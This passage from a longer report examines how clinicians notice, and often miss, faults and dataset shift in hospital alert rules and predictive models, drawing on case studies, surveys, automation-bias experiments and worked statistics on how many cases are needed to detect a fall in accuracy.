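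In both the amiodarone and the antiplatelet case, the software failed to recognize a drug that the patient was taking. This suppressed the amiodarone reminder, which requires the drug to be present, and triggered false antiplatelet alerts, which require the drug to be absent. A single rule can produce both kinds of error. If the laboratory had changed the TSH test's code instead of the pharmacy changing amiodarone's, the reminder would have kept appearing for patients tested the week before, and their doctors would probably have complained.

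*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. A hospital laboratory introduced a new TSH assay and changed the test's code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that recommended the test then began to appear for patients who had recently had it. So whether clinicians can see the effect of a changed code depends partly on how the rule is written.

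An even closer comparison is an alert that did not distinguish cyclosporine eye drops from cyclosporine given by mouth or into a vein. Given by mouth or into a vein, the drug prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, and doctors have to monitor its level in the blood. The eye drops treat dry eyes, hardly enter the blood and need no monitoring. Doctors who received the alert for patients with dry eyes dismissed it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

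Timolol is a beta-blocker that also comes as eye drops for glaucoma. Several organizations had alerts that recommended a beta-blocker for certain heart patients who were not taking one. These alerts counted the eye drops as a beta-blocker, so they did not appear for patients who used timolol for their eyes and still needed a beta-blocker for their heart. Unlike the same mistake in the cyclosporine alerts, this one gave doctors nothing to object to.

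*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes both cases, which are among nine that the researchers collected from their own organizations. Users' comments revealed the cyclosporine fault and two others, all of which caused false alerts. One of the researchers found a fault that caused missed alerts by chance. The alert was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who were not yet receiving any. In 2021, varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, also became available as a nasal spray for dry eyes, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. The researcher saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check the list of drugs behind the alert.

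### How many faults do users catch?

Surveys seem to show that users catch most faults. Wright, Hickman and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to an association of chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who responded, 27 said that their organization had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. When asked how they had found the malfunctions, with more than one answer allowed, 24 mentioned reports from users, 14 mentioned their own use of the system, nine mentioned ongoing testing, and six mentioned reviews of reports on the alerts' performance.

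The officers most often attributed the faults to upgrades of the record software and to changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each. Finlayson and colleagues discuss both as causes of dataset shift.

But the survey can't show that users catch most faults, because the officers could only report faults that somebody had discovered. Suppose a hospital has 100 faulty alerts. Users report 20, a review of performance data finds another five, and nobody discovers the remaining 75. Users would have reported 80% of the known faults but only 20% of all faults. The officers did not seem to think they knew of every fault. None was totally confident that existing procedures could prevent or detect all faults before they reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident. The sample was also small, and officers who had experienced faults may have been more likely to respond.

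Such a count will also consist mostly of user reports wherever nobody else is looking for faults. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an interview study in an Australian health district, members of the clinical informatics team said they could hardly detect errors caused by the software without clinicians' help. One said they had nothing to alert them and needed clinicians to report what was happening on the wards.

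Wright, Ai and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using several methods to collect 68 faults from 14 American organizations. They held 92 interviews with staff at five of the organizations and asked for further cases through professional mailing lists. These methods would find only faults that somebody already knew about, so they also searched daily alert counts from four organizations and users' comments from one.

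| How people discovered the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
| Somebody reviewed how often the alert appeared | 17 |
| Somebody read the comments of users who had dismissed the alert | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Other ways | 4 |

Users had reported just over half of the faults even in this wider search. The most common effect was false alerts, with 33 cases, followed by missed alerts, with 18. In most of the rest, the alert appeared for the right patients but showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. Wright, Ai and colleagues observe that users were much more likely to report false alerts than missed ones. The proportions still depend on where the researchers looked, and a larger search of the alert counts would probably have lowered the share of faults reported by users.

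In one of the 68 cases, a hospital used an outside service to judge whether the scans doctors ordered were appropriate. A connection failed, and the hospital received no results from the service for four days. An alert that had appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped appearing, and nobody complained. An automatic monitor caught the fault.

The best test is to search for faults without relying on users, then check whether any user had reported them. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues did this at Oregon Health and Science University in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017). They graphed five years of data on 226 alerts and investigated 21 with suspicious changes. Eight had innocent explanations, four were confirmed faults, and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the analysts who maintained the alerts had previously identified any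 of the four faults.

Three of these four made alerts disappear, or nearly so:

- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin, which had appeared roughly 60 to 100 times a month, fell below 10 after pharmacy staff updated the list of drugs that doctors could order.
- A reminder to give flu vaccinations before patients went home was absent for two whole flu seasons. An analyst was supposed to switch it on each year and was on leave both times.
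- A warning that a cancer patient had no recorded height, which doctors need to calculate doses of many chemotherapy drugs, stopped after the hospital discontinued the clinic's department in the software. Such departments exist mainly for scheduling and billing, so this can happen with almost no visible change in the clinic itself.

In the fourth case, an alert about antiplatelet drugs became at least twice as frequent in October 2010, after somebody edited its list of drugs. The edit should have made the alert rarer, and pharmacy specialists could not explain the increase. No user had reported it, so clinicians evidently don't report every increase in alerts. The small number of extra alerts may explain why. The Oregon alert had been appearing about 200 times a month, so doubling it added around seven alerts a day, whereas the fault in a similar Boston alert added more than 3,600 a day.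 Clinicians probably react to how many extra alerts they each get, and a doctor in Oregon might have got one every few weeks.

The Oregon study may underestimate how often users catch faults. If a user reported a fault and an analyst fixed it the same day, the monthly counts might barely have changed, and the researchers could have missed it. Four faults are also too few to estimate a rate. Still, the study shows that alerts can disappear for months or years at a large hospital without anyone reporting it.

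### Comments that nobody was reading

Users can also notice a fault and write it down without reporting it to anyone who could fix it. At Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes the Brigham, a doctor who dismissed an alert could type a reason. These comments were meant for auditing, and the team that maintained the alerts did not routinely read them. A student reviewing dismissed alerts noticed that some comments sounded angry.

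Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Cranky comments*. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules triggered at least one alert, and 120 of these had at least 10 comments each, with 36,369 comments between them. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared when the rule's stated conditions were not met. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. In total, 75 of the 120 rules had a problem, or 27% of all 282.

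The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert warned of low or unmeasured potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. Doctors objected that they had measured the potassium and that it was normal. The laboratory sometimes entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (red blood cells in the sample had burst) where the rule required a number, and this triggered the alert. After the team corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474, which suggests that about half had been false. Another alert prompted doctors to prescribe a beta-blocker to patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug list put carvedilol in a different class.

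Clinicians' knowledge also helped diagnose faults in a later study, *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025). Researchers identified eight faults in an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and chart reviews.

The tone of comments was a better guide to faulty rules than how often alerts received comments. Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules by the share of alerts that received a comment, and the ranking did no better than chance at separating faulty rules from sound ones (AUC 0.49). Doctors also dismiss sound alerts, and often say why. Ranking the rules by the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation worked better (AUC 0.72), and 16 of the top 20 rules had a fault, compared with about 12 expected in a random selection of 20.

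The 27% is much higher than the four confirmed faults among 226 alerts in Oregon, although both hospital groups used Epic's record software by then. Most of the difference is probably due to the method. A graph of daily counts can reveal a fault only if the count changes, and a rule that has been wrong since its first day may have a steady count. Comments can reveal such a fault, but only if the alert appeared. A rule that had stopped working altogether would have received none, and Aaron and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They counted a rule as broken if it produced even one wrong alert, so some of the 62 rules may have worked for most patients.

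### From hand-written rules to learned models

Of the 68 faults in the American collection, 37 had been present since the alert was introduced, so they are mistakes in design or construction. The other 31 are closer to dataset shift, because the alert worked until something changed. In most of these cases, a code, a piece of software or the rule itself changed, not the patients or the way doctors treated them.

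*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, includes an example of a change in practice. The researchers screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work, using data from January to June 2023. They looked only at alerts that staff had overridden, so they could not detect missing ones. Eleven alerts accounted for almost half of all overrides, and three of these had increased sharply.

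One of the three alerts warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the patient's infection. Overrides rose abruptly in April 2023, mostly at one site, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask. Technical staff found no error in the alert's rule and no change to it. A panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert and could not explain the increase, so the researchers assembled focus groups. They learned that bedside nurses at the site thought handling the alert was infection control staff's job, not theirs. Many of the nurses were new, and the site's patients and infection rules were unusually complicated. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff.

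The nurses' views helped explain the problem, but the researchers had found the increase on a dashboard. They would not have learned much from the overrides alone, because staff overrode the eleven most-overridden alerts about 95% of the time and the others about 75% of the time.

Clinicians may find faults in a learned model even harder to notice than faults in a rule. A doctor can usually check a rule-based alert against the patient's chart. For example, an alert that a patient is not taking a beta-blocker is wrong if the chart shows that the patient takes carvedilol, which is a beta-blocker. Most of the comments that Aaron and colleagues quote correct errors of this kind. But one patient's outcome can't disprove a predicted risk, as with the ovarian tumor model.

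The doctor would therefore need to see several patients to have even weak evidence of a fault, whereas a single patient with eye drops was enough to reveal the fault in the cyclosporine alert. In the invented model from earlier, PPV falls from 47% to 20% when the condition becomes rarer, so five alerts in a row would all be false about 4% of the time before the change and 33% of the time after it. A nurse who sees such a run has some reason to suspect the model, but it can also happen when nothing is wrong, and any five alerts after the change will usually include at least one true one.

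Clinicians may also be used to disagreeing with a model even when it works as intended. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at the Brigham said they often disagreed with the sepsis flag and didn't think it had ever helped them catch a new case. If the flag became half as accurate, this clinician's experience of it would hardly change.

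Rules and models also respond differently to a lost input. When the antiplatelet rule could no longer identify any antiplatelet drugs, it gave the wrong answer for every patient with coronary artery disease who was taking one. A learned model that loses an input usually still gives a plausible score, as in the lactate example. An error in such a score is harder to notice than a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, which no clinician would have overlooked.

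Clinicians may therefore be worse at detecting faults in models than the record of broken alerts suggests. But some faults in models are just as obvious, such as the hypothetical change of units that gave healthy patients a risk of 99%. The Michigan nurses' reports about the sepsis model also fit the pattern from Boston, because the nurses were responding to a surge in alerts that interfered with their work.

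In other ways, the comparison may underestimate clinicians. The missing reminders in Boston and Oregon were mostly for routine tests, vaccinations and paperwork, and busy doctors may not have noticed they were gone. Staff might be quicker to notice the loss of an alert they depended on in emergencies. Many models also display a score for every patient, even when it is too low to trigger an alert. A doctor can then see a low score for a patient who is plainly getting worse, and can dispute it if they trust their own assessment.

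## Comparing the model's output with one's own judgment

To dispute a score, a doctor needs their own judgment to compare it with. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* advises clinicians to note when a model's predictions and their clinical judgment diverge, "as in the sepsis example". The example doesn't quite fit, because Michigan's nurses reported too many alerts, and a nurse can be overwhelmed by alerts without disagreeing with any of them. Still, a doctor who sees a risk of 60% for a patient who seems well has noticed a divergence, though it is difficult to know what it means.

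### What a disagreement can mean

When a doctor and a model disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose the model is right about 85% of patients, the doctor is right about 75%, and their errors are independent. Then the model is right and the doctor is wrong for 21% of patients (0.85 × 0.25), and the reverse is true for 11% (0.15 × 0.75). They would disagree about nearly a third of patients, and if the doctor reported every disagreement, about two-thirds of the reports would be cases the doctor got wrong.

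*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found something similar. Clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and it was correct 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33. Professors of otology were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, while junior residents were right in 8 of 48. So clinicians were usually wrong even when they had reconsidered and still disagreed. Such mistaken rejections will become more common as models improve. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, test selection and treatment recommendations among the tasks at which language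 models reportedly outperform physicians.

A doctor and a model can give different risk estimates for the same patient without either being wrong. Suppose a model that uses only blood results gives a patient a 30% risk of deteriorating, while the doctor, who can also see that the patient is sitting up and eating breakfast, estimates 10%. Both estimates can be well calibrated, because 30% of all patients with those blood results may deteriorate, but only 10% of those who are also sitting up and eating.

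A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of dataset shift. An increase in disagreements is better evidence, but the increase may be small. For a yes-or-no question, if the model is right with probability m and the doctor with probability d, and their errors are independent, then

share of patients they disagree about = m(1 − d) + d(1 − m).

If the model's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% and the doctor's stays at 75%, the share of patients on whom they disagree rises from 32.5% to 40%, only half as many percentage points as the model's accuracy fell. The rise is smaller because the doctor is also wrong about a quarter of patients, and when the model makes a new error on one of them, the two start to agree.

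### Agreeing after seeing the answer

These calculations assume that the doctor reaches a judgment before seeing the model's output. In practice, the score is often already on the screen, and the doctor may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag.

Agreement then becomes much less informative. If a doctor who is right 75% of the time independently agrees with the model that is right 70% of the time, the chance that the model is right rises to 88%. But suppose the doctor sees the output first and adopts it in four out of five cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, which is about how often the clinicians in the ear study did so. The doctor now agrees with the model for 92% of patients, and the model is right for only 72% of those, barely more than the 70% it gets right overall.

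The same habit hides a loss of accuracy. When the model's accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, the disagreements that remain visible rise only from 6.5% to 8%.

The order in which doctors see information seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own assessment before the software shows the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar system for a trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI compared the two assessments. Recording the doctor's assessment first would make disagreements more informative, but doctors would have to enter an extra judgment for every patient,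 including the many about whom they and the model agree.

### What one caseload can reveal

A clinician who learns what happened to the patients can check the model directly. How many patients this takes depends on the size of the change. Suppose the PPV used to be p₀ and is now p₁. The number of alerts with known outcomes needed to detect the change is about

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

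The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, counting changes in either direction (a two-sided test). The 0.8416 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). The square roots measure how much individual outcomes vary by chance.

In the earlier example, where the condition becomes rarer and the PPV falls from 47% to 20%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.499 + 0.8416 × 0.4)/0.27 = 4.87, and squaring this gives about 24 alerts. The clinician should become suspicious if six or fewer of the 24 are correct, which would happen about 2% of the time with the old PPV and 81% of the time with the new one.

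Smaller changes take far more cases to detect. The table applies the formula to several changes, including the rise in disagreements calculated above. The monthly caseloads are invented but plausible for one clinician.

| Change | Cases needed | Cases per month | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV falls from 47% to 20% | 24 alerts | 10 | 10 weeks |
| PPV falls from 30% to 20% | 153 alerts | 10 | 15 months |
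| True risk is 13% where the model says 10% | 843 patients | 20 | 3.5 years |
| Disagreements rise from 32.5% to 40% (doctor judges first) | 315 patients | 80 | 4 months |
| Disagreements rise from 6.5% to 8% (doctor sees the output first) | 2,250 patients | 80 | 28 months |

If 30 clinicians pooled their alerts, they would have 300 a month and could detect the fall from 30% to 20% in about two weeks instead of 15 months. Pooling works only if the change affects all their patients.

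Even these figures are optimistic for a single clinician, because the formula assumes that the old PPV is known exactly. A nurse estimating it from their own earlier alerts would need about 293 alerts from before the PPV fell from 30% to 20% and another 293 from afterwards. The nurse would also have to record every outcome, since people remember a striking false alert better than an unremarkable true one.

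Separate tallies also produce false alarms. If 30 clinicians each ran this test on a model that hadn't changed, on average one or two would still find a significant change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor models through formal hypothesis testing, with controlled error rates. A clinician who relies on a general impression of the alerts doesn't know their own error rate.

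One clear advantage of judging first, shown in the table, is that a doctor knows immediately whether they disagree with the model. The PPV and the true risk can be calculated only once the outcomes are known.

### Late outcomes and treatment that works

For some conditions, the outcomes take a long time to learn. The suicide-risk models described earlier predict attempts over the next 90 days, so a psychiatrist who has collected enough alerts must still wait another three months for the last outcomes. The heart-risk calculators predict events up to ten years ahead. By the time enough outcomes are known, the patient population may have changed again.

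Treatment makes a drop in PPV harder to interpret. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, and 47 of these patients would deteriorate without treatment. The alerts prompt doctors to treat the patients early, which prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 23 or 24 patients now deteriorate, so the model's PPV appears to be about 24%, although it identified the right patients. A doctor who counted outcomes would see nearly the same thing as when the condition became rarer and the PPV fell to 20%. If a ward began responding better to alerts, its staff could wrongly conclude that the model had broken.

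The bias can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If a hospital counts patients as having had sepsis when doctors prescribed certain antibiotics, an alert that persuades a doctor to prescribe them helps create the record that later counts the alert as correct. The doctor may sincerely remember the alert as having identified a real case of sepsis.

Doctors can partly get around this by looking at evidence from before treatment. For example, a blood culture taken before the first dose of antibiotics can show an infection that the drugs then cure. But many predictions, such as heart-risk scores, can't be checked this way.

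### Experiments with faulty models

Judging a model may also be harder in practice than these calculations suggest, because clinicians must first recognize each error. Researchers have tested whether they do by deliberately showing them wrong outputs.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two patients without AI to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had systematically biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by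 biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older.

This is close to what happens when a model has learned a shortcut, as the New York hip-fracture model did. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The clinicians would have done better to ignore the biased model, but many evidently didn't recognize when to ignore it.

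Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The heatmap could reveal that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as the low bone density common in very old patients. With these explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. This was about 2.3 points better than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or not at all. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, nearly 67% of the participants had not known that models could be systematically biased, which would have made it harder for them to look for bias.

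The effect was much larger in an experiment with mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

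| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch says it was surprising that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists. These radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience but gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

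The experiment resembles using a model that works at first and then begins to fail, because the share of wrong suggestions rose from none to 30%. A radiologist who had rated each mammogram independently could have noticed the change. But the gap in the table exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions, and part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

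How much experience protects people from following incorrect AI output is less clear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that incorrect output doesn't affect experts, and it did affect the very experienced mammogram readers. But the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. A hospital might therefore give more weight to complaints from experienced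 clinicians. It would still need to consider complaints from others, because experts may handle few of the cases.

Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop physicians from following a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six patients contained deliberate errors.

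Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six patients. Only three of the cases had errors, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, physicians scored about 28 points lower where the advice was wrong. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

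In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. The number of rejections from such a group would rise if the model got worse, but it would include many rejections of correct recommendations even when nothing was wrong.

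These experiments mostly test whether people notice that a single output is wrong. Noticing dataset shift means recognizing a change in the pattern of outputs, often over weeks, and a clinician can do one without the other. A nurse may accept each doubtful alert and still realize at the end of the month that few of the patients were ill. Or a doctor may correctly reject ten bad predictions without noticing that they form a pattern. None of these experiments changed a model's inputs partway through and then asked the clinicians whether something was different.

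### Sixty patients with a wrong label

The closest experiment let physicians learn from a series of outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians, averaging 13 years of experience, to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

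Patients labeled highly sensitive benefited no more from the drug than the others did. In both groups, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. They also considered the AI fairly reliable, rating it 3.65 out of 5.

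A physician's own treatment decisions could make the label seem correct. With these treatment rates, a typical physician would give the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 in the second. The physician would see more recoveries in the group where the AI had predicted them, but only because they had treated more of that group. They would also leave just three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. The rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% who recovered with the drug, which suggests that many physicians didn't subtract the recoveries expected without it.

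This counts against clinicians, but less than it may seem. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, even a statistician could estimate the difference in recovery rates only to within about 28 percentage points either way. The data could not have ruled out a modest difference, so a physician who initially trusted the label had some excuse for continuing to trust it. The result of a second experiment is more worrying. Vinas and colleagues report that the physicians failed to realize that the drug had no effect on anyone.

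The label was also wrong from the first patient. Before dataset shift occurs, a clinician may have used a working model for months, which gives them something to compare with but also a reason to trust the model. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger. The 60 outcomes were immediate and unambiguous, unlike most outcomes on a real ward.

### The case against relying on vigilance

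Finlayson and colleagues list automation bias as its own kind of dataset shift, because a model can change how people use it. In their supplement, they note that older computer aids for mammography appeared to improve radiologists' performance in early studies, but some later analyses found that performance got worse. Their main advice to clinicians is to "strive to remain vigilant for cognitive biases", but automation bias itself makes clinicians less vigilant.

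Several critics think this method can't work. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that hospitals rely too heavily on human watchfulness to make AI safe, and suggest designing systems that support it. Watchfulness fails, according to a brief from the federal agency AHRQ, because people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and become less alert over time when errors are rare (a "vigilance decrement"). They also rely on automation more when they are short of time, and time pressure is often why a hospital bought the software. They look less closely at an output that matches what they already suspected.

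After a model has worked well for two years, its users have reason to stop checking it, so they may miss the dataset shift if a software update then breaks one of its inputs. AHRQ adds that clinicians who depend on AI for long enough may lose some of their ability to do the task without it. Their own judgment would then be a weaker check on the model's output.

Disagreeing with a model can also burden the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a *BMJ* article, describes an endocrinologist who considers a thyroid nodule a harmless cyst after examining it by ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document why and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Toro-Tobon calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients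 and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

A doctor who disagrees with a model's recommendation to biopsy, but orders the biopsy anyway to be safe, leaves no sign of the disagreement. Defensive medicine can therefore hide a faulty model as effectively as automation bias does, even if the doctor's own judgment is always right.

Others also criticize the working conditions. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a business school professor, says that assistive AI risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) writes that human review often becomes cursory approval under time pressure and institutional constraints. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes an argument that oversight is meaningful only if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, and have the authority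 to challenge them and the ability to intervene. A nurse who gets an unexplained score during a busy shift may have none of these.

### What a few reports are worth

The critics mainly dispute that a clinician will catch each wrong output before it harms a patient. Detecting dataset shift is easier in one respect, because nobody has to catch every error. Suppose a fault produces 100 wrong outputs in a month, and clinicians catch only one in five, about the same proportion as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. This protects patients poorly, since 80 wrong outputs go unnoticed. But if clinicians report one in ten of the 20 they catch, the hospital still gets two reports.

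Two reports prove nothing, but they may be enough to justify a check. Suppose 30 nurses each check whether their last five alerts were all false. As in the earlier example, the chance of this is about 4% with a PPV of 47% and 33% with a PPV of 20%. Suppose also that only one in five nurses with such a run reports it, and that before any reports there is a 2% chance that the PPV has fallen to 20%. The chance that it has fallen is then:

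- about 3% after one report
- about 19% after two
- about 66% after three.

One report hardly matters, because among 30 nurses somebody will often have such a run by bad luck, but the second and third matter much more. At 19%, it would be wrong to switch the model off on this evidence alone, but a hospital that can check the alerts in an afternoon should probably check them. The calculation assumes that the nurses report independently. If one nurse complains at a staff meeting and two others then agree, their reports are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. Nurses also can't report a fault this way, however many of them there are, if its only effect is missing alerts. Missing alerts can go unreported for years, as happened with the broken reminders.

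Clinicians can also explain why they disagree with the model, which a count of reports doesn't capture. They talk to patients, examine them and know what happened on the ward that morning, and much of this information never reaches the model. When the endocrinologist says that the thyroid tool keeps flagging cysts, a developer can collect images of cysts and test the tool on them. Specific reports like this one and the comment about eye drops can be worth following up even if only one person makes them.

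Some evidence suggests that clinicians catch errors they can check for themselves. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the patient's data. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. However, they could check the model's statements against the record. For instance, one response included a heart scan abnormality that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. A risk score of 30% contains no statement that can be checked this way, so the cardiologists' success may not carry over to risk scores unless the screen also shows the score's inputs.

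## From a clinician's report to a correction, and what automatic monitoring adds

Suppose a nurse notices that a patient with a lactate of 5 has a deterioration score of only 11%. As in the invented example from earlier, an update has changed the code for lactate, and the model has been filling in a normal value for everyone since. The model will keep missing sick patients until somebody repairs the link between the lactate field and the model, and several things have to happen first:

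1. The nurse has to suspect the model and decide that the score is worth reporting.
2. The nurse has to find a channel, such as a help desk, a comment box or a colleague.
3. The report has to reach someone who knows that the model uses lactate and where its program looks for it.
4. Somebody has to connect it with other reports, because one low score proves little.
5. Somebody has to find the cause.
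6. Someone with the authority to do so has to repair the link. With other faults, they might recalibrate the model, retrain it or switch it off.

If each step succeeded 70% of the time, regardless of how the others went, only about 12% of such observations would lead to a correction.

### Where reports get lost

Even people whose job is to know about errors are often unsure whether they have come across an AI error. ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

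Clinicians who suspect an error may not know what to do next. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians also described limited legal and organizational support for responding to errors. Eight clinicians are too few to show how common this is, but a nurse who sees a strange lactate score would need that support.

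If the nurse calls the help desk, the person who answers will probably open the chart, find the lactate displayed correctly and conclude that nothing is wrong. Only someone who knows that the model gets its data by a different route would look further.

Reports can also go to different places. In the earlier calculation, three independent reports raised the chance of a fault to about 66%, while a single report raised it only to about 3%. If one report goes to the help desk, another to the vendor and the third to a ward manager, each recipient sees only one and has little reason to act.

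### A rating form and a comment box

The number of comments a hospital receives depends heavily on where it asks for them. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compared two channels for comments on rule-based alerts at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Every alert displayed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking a face opened a comment form, and the software immediately emailed each comment to the team that maintained the alerts. Clinicians who overrode an alert could also type a reason in the alert itself, and the team received these reasons in a daily email.

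| January 2019 to June 2022 | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts displayed | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Comments through the rating form | 2,033 | 606 |
| People who left them | 1,128 | 360 |
| Override comments | 393,444 | 229,826 |
| People who left them | 35,832 | 14,628 |

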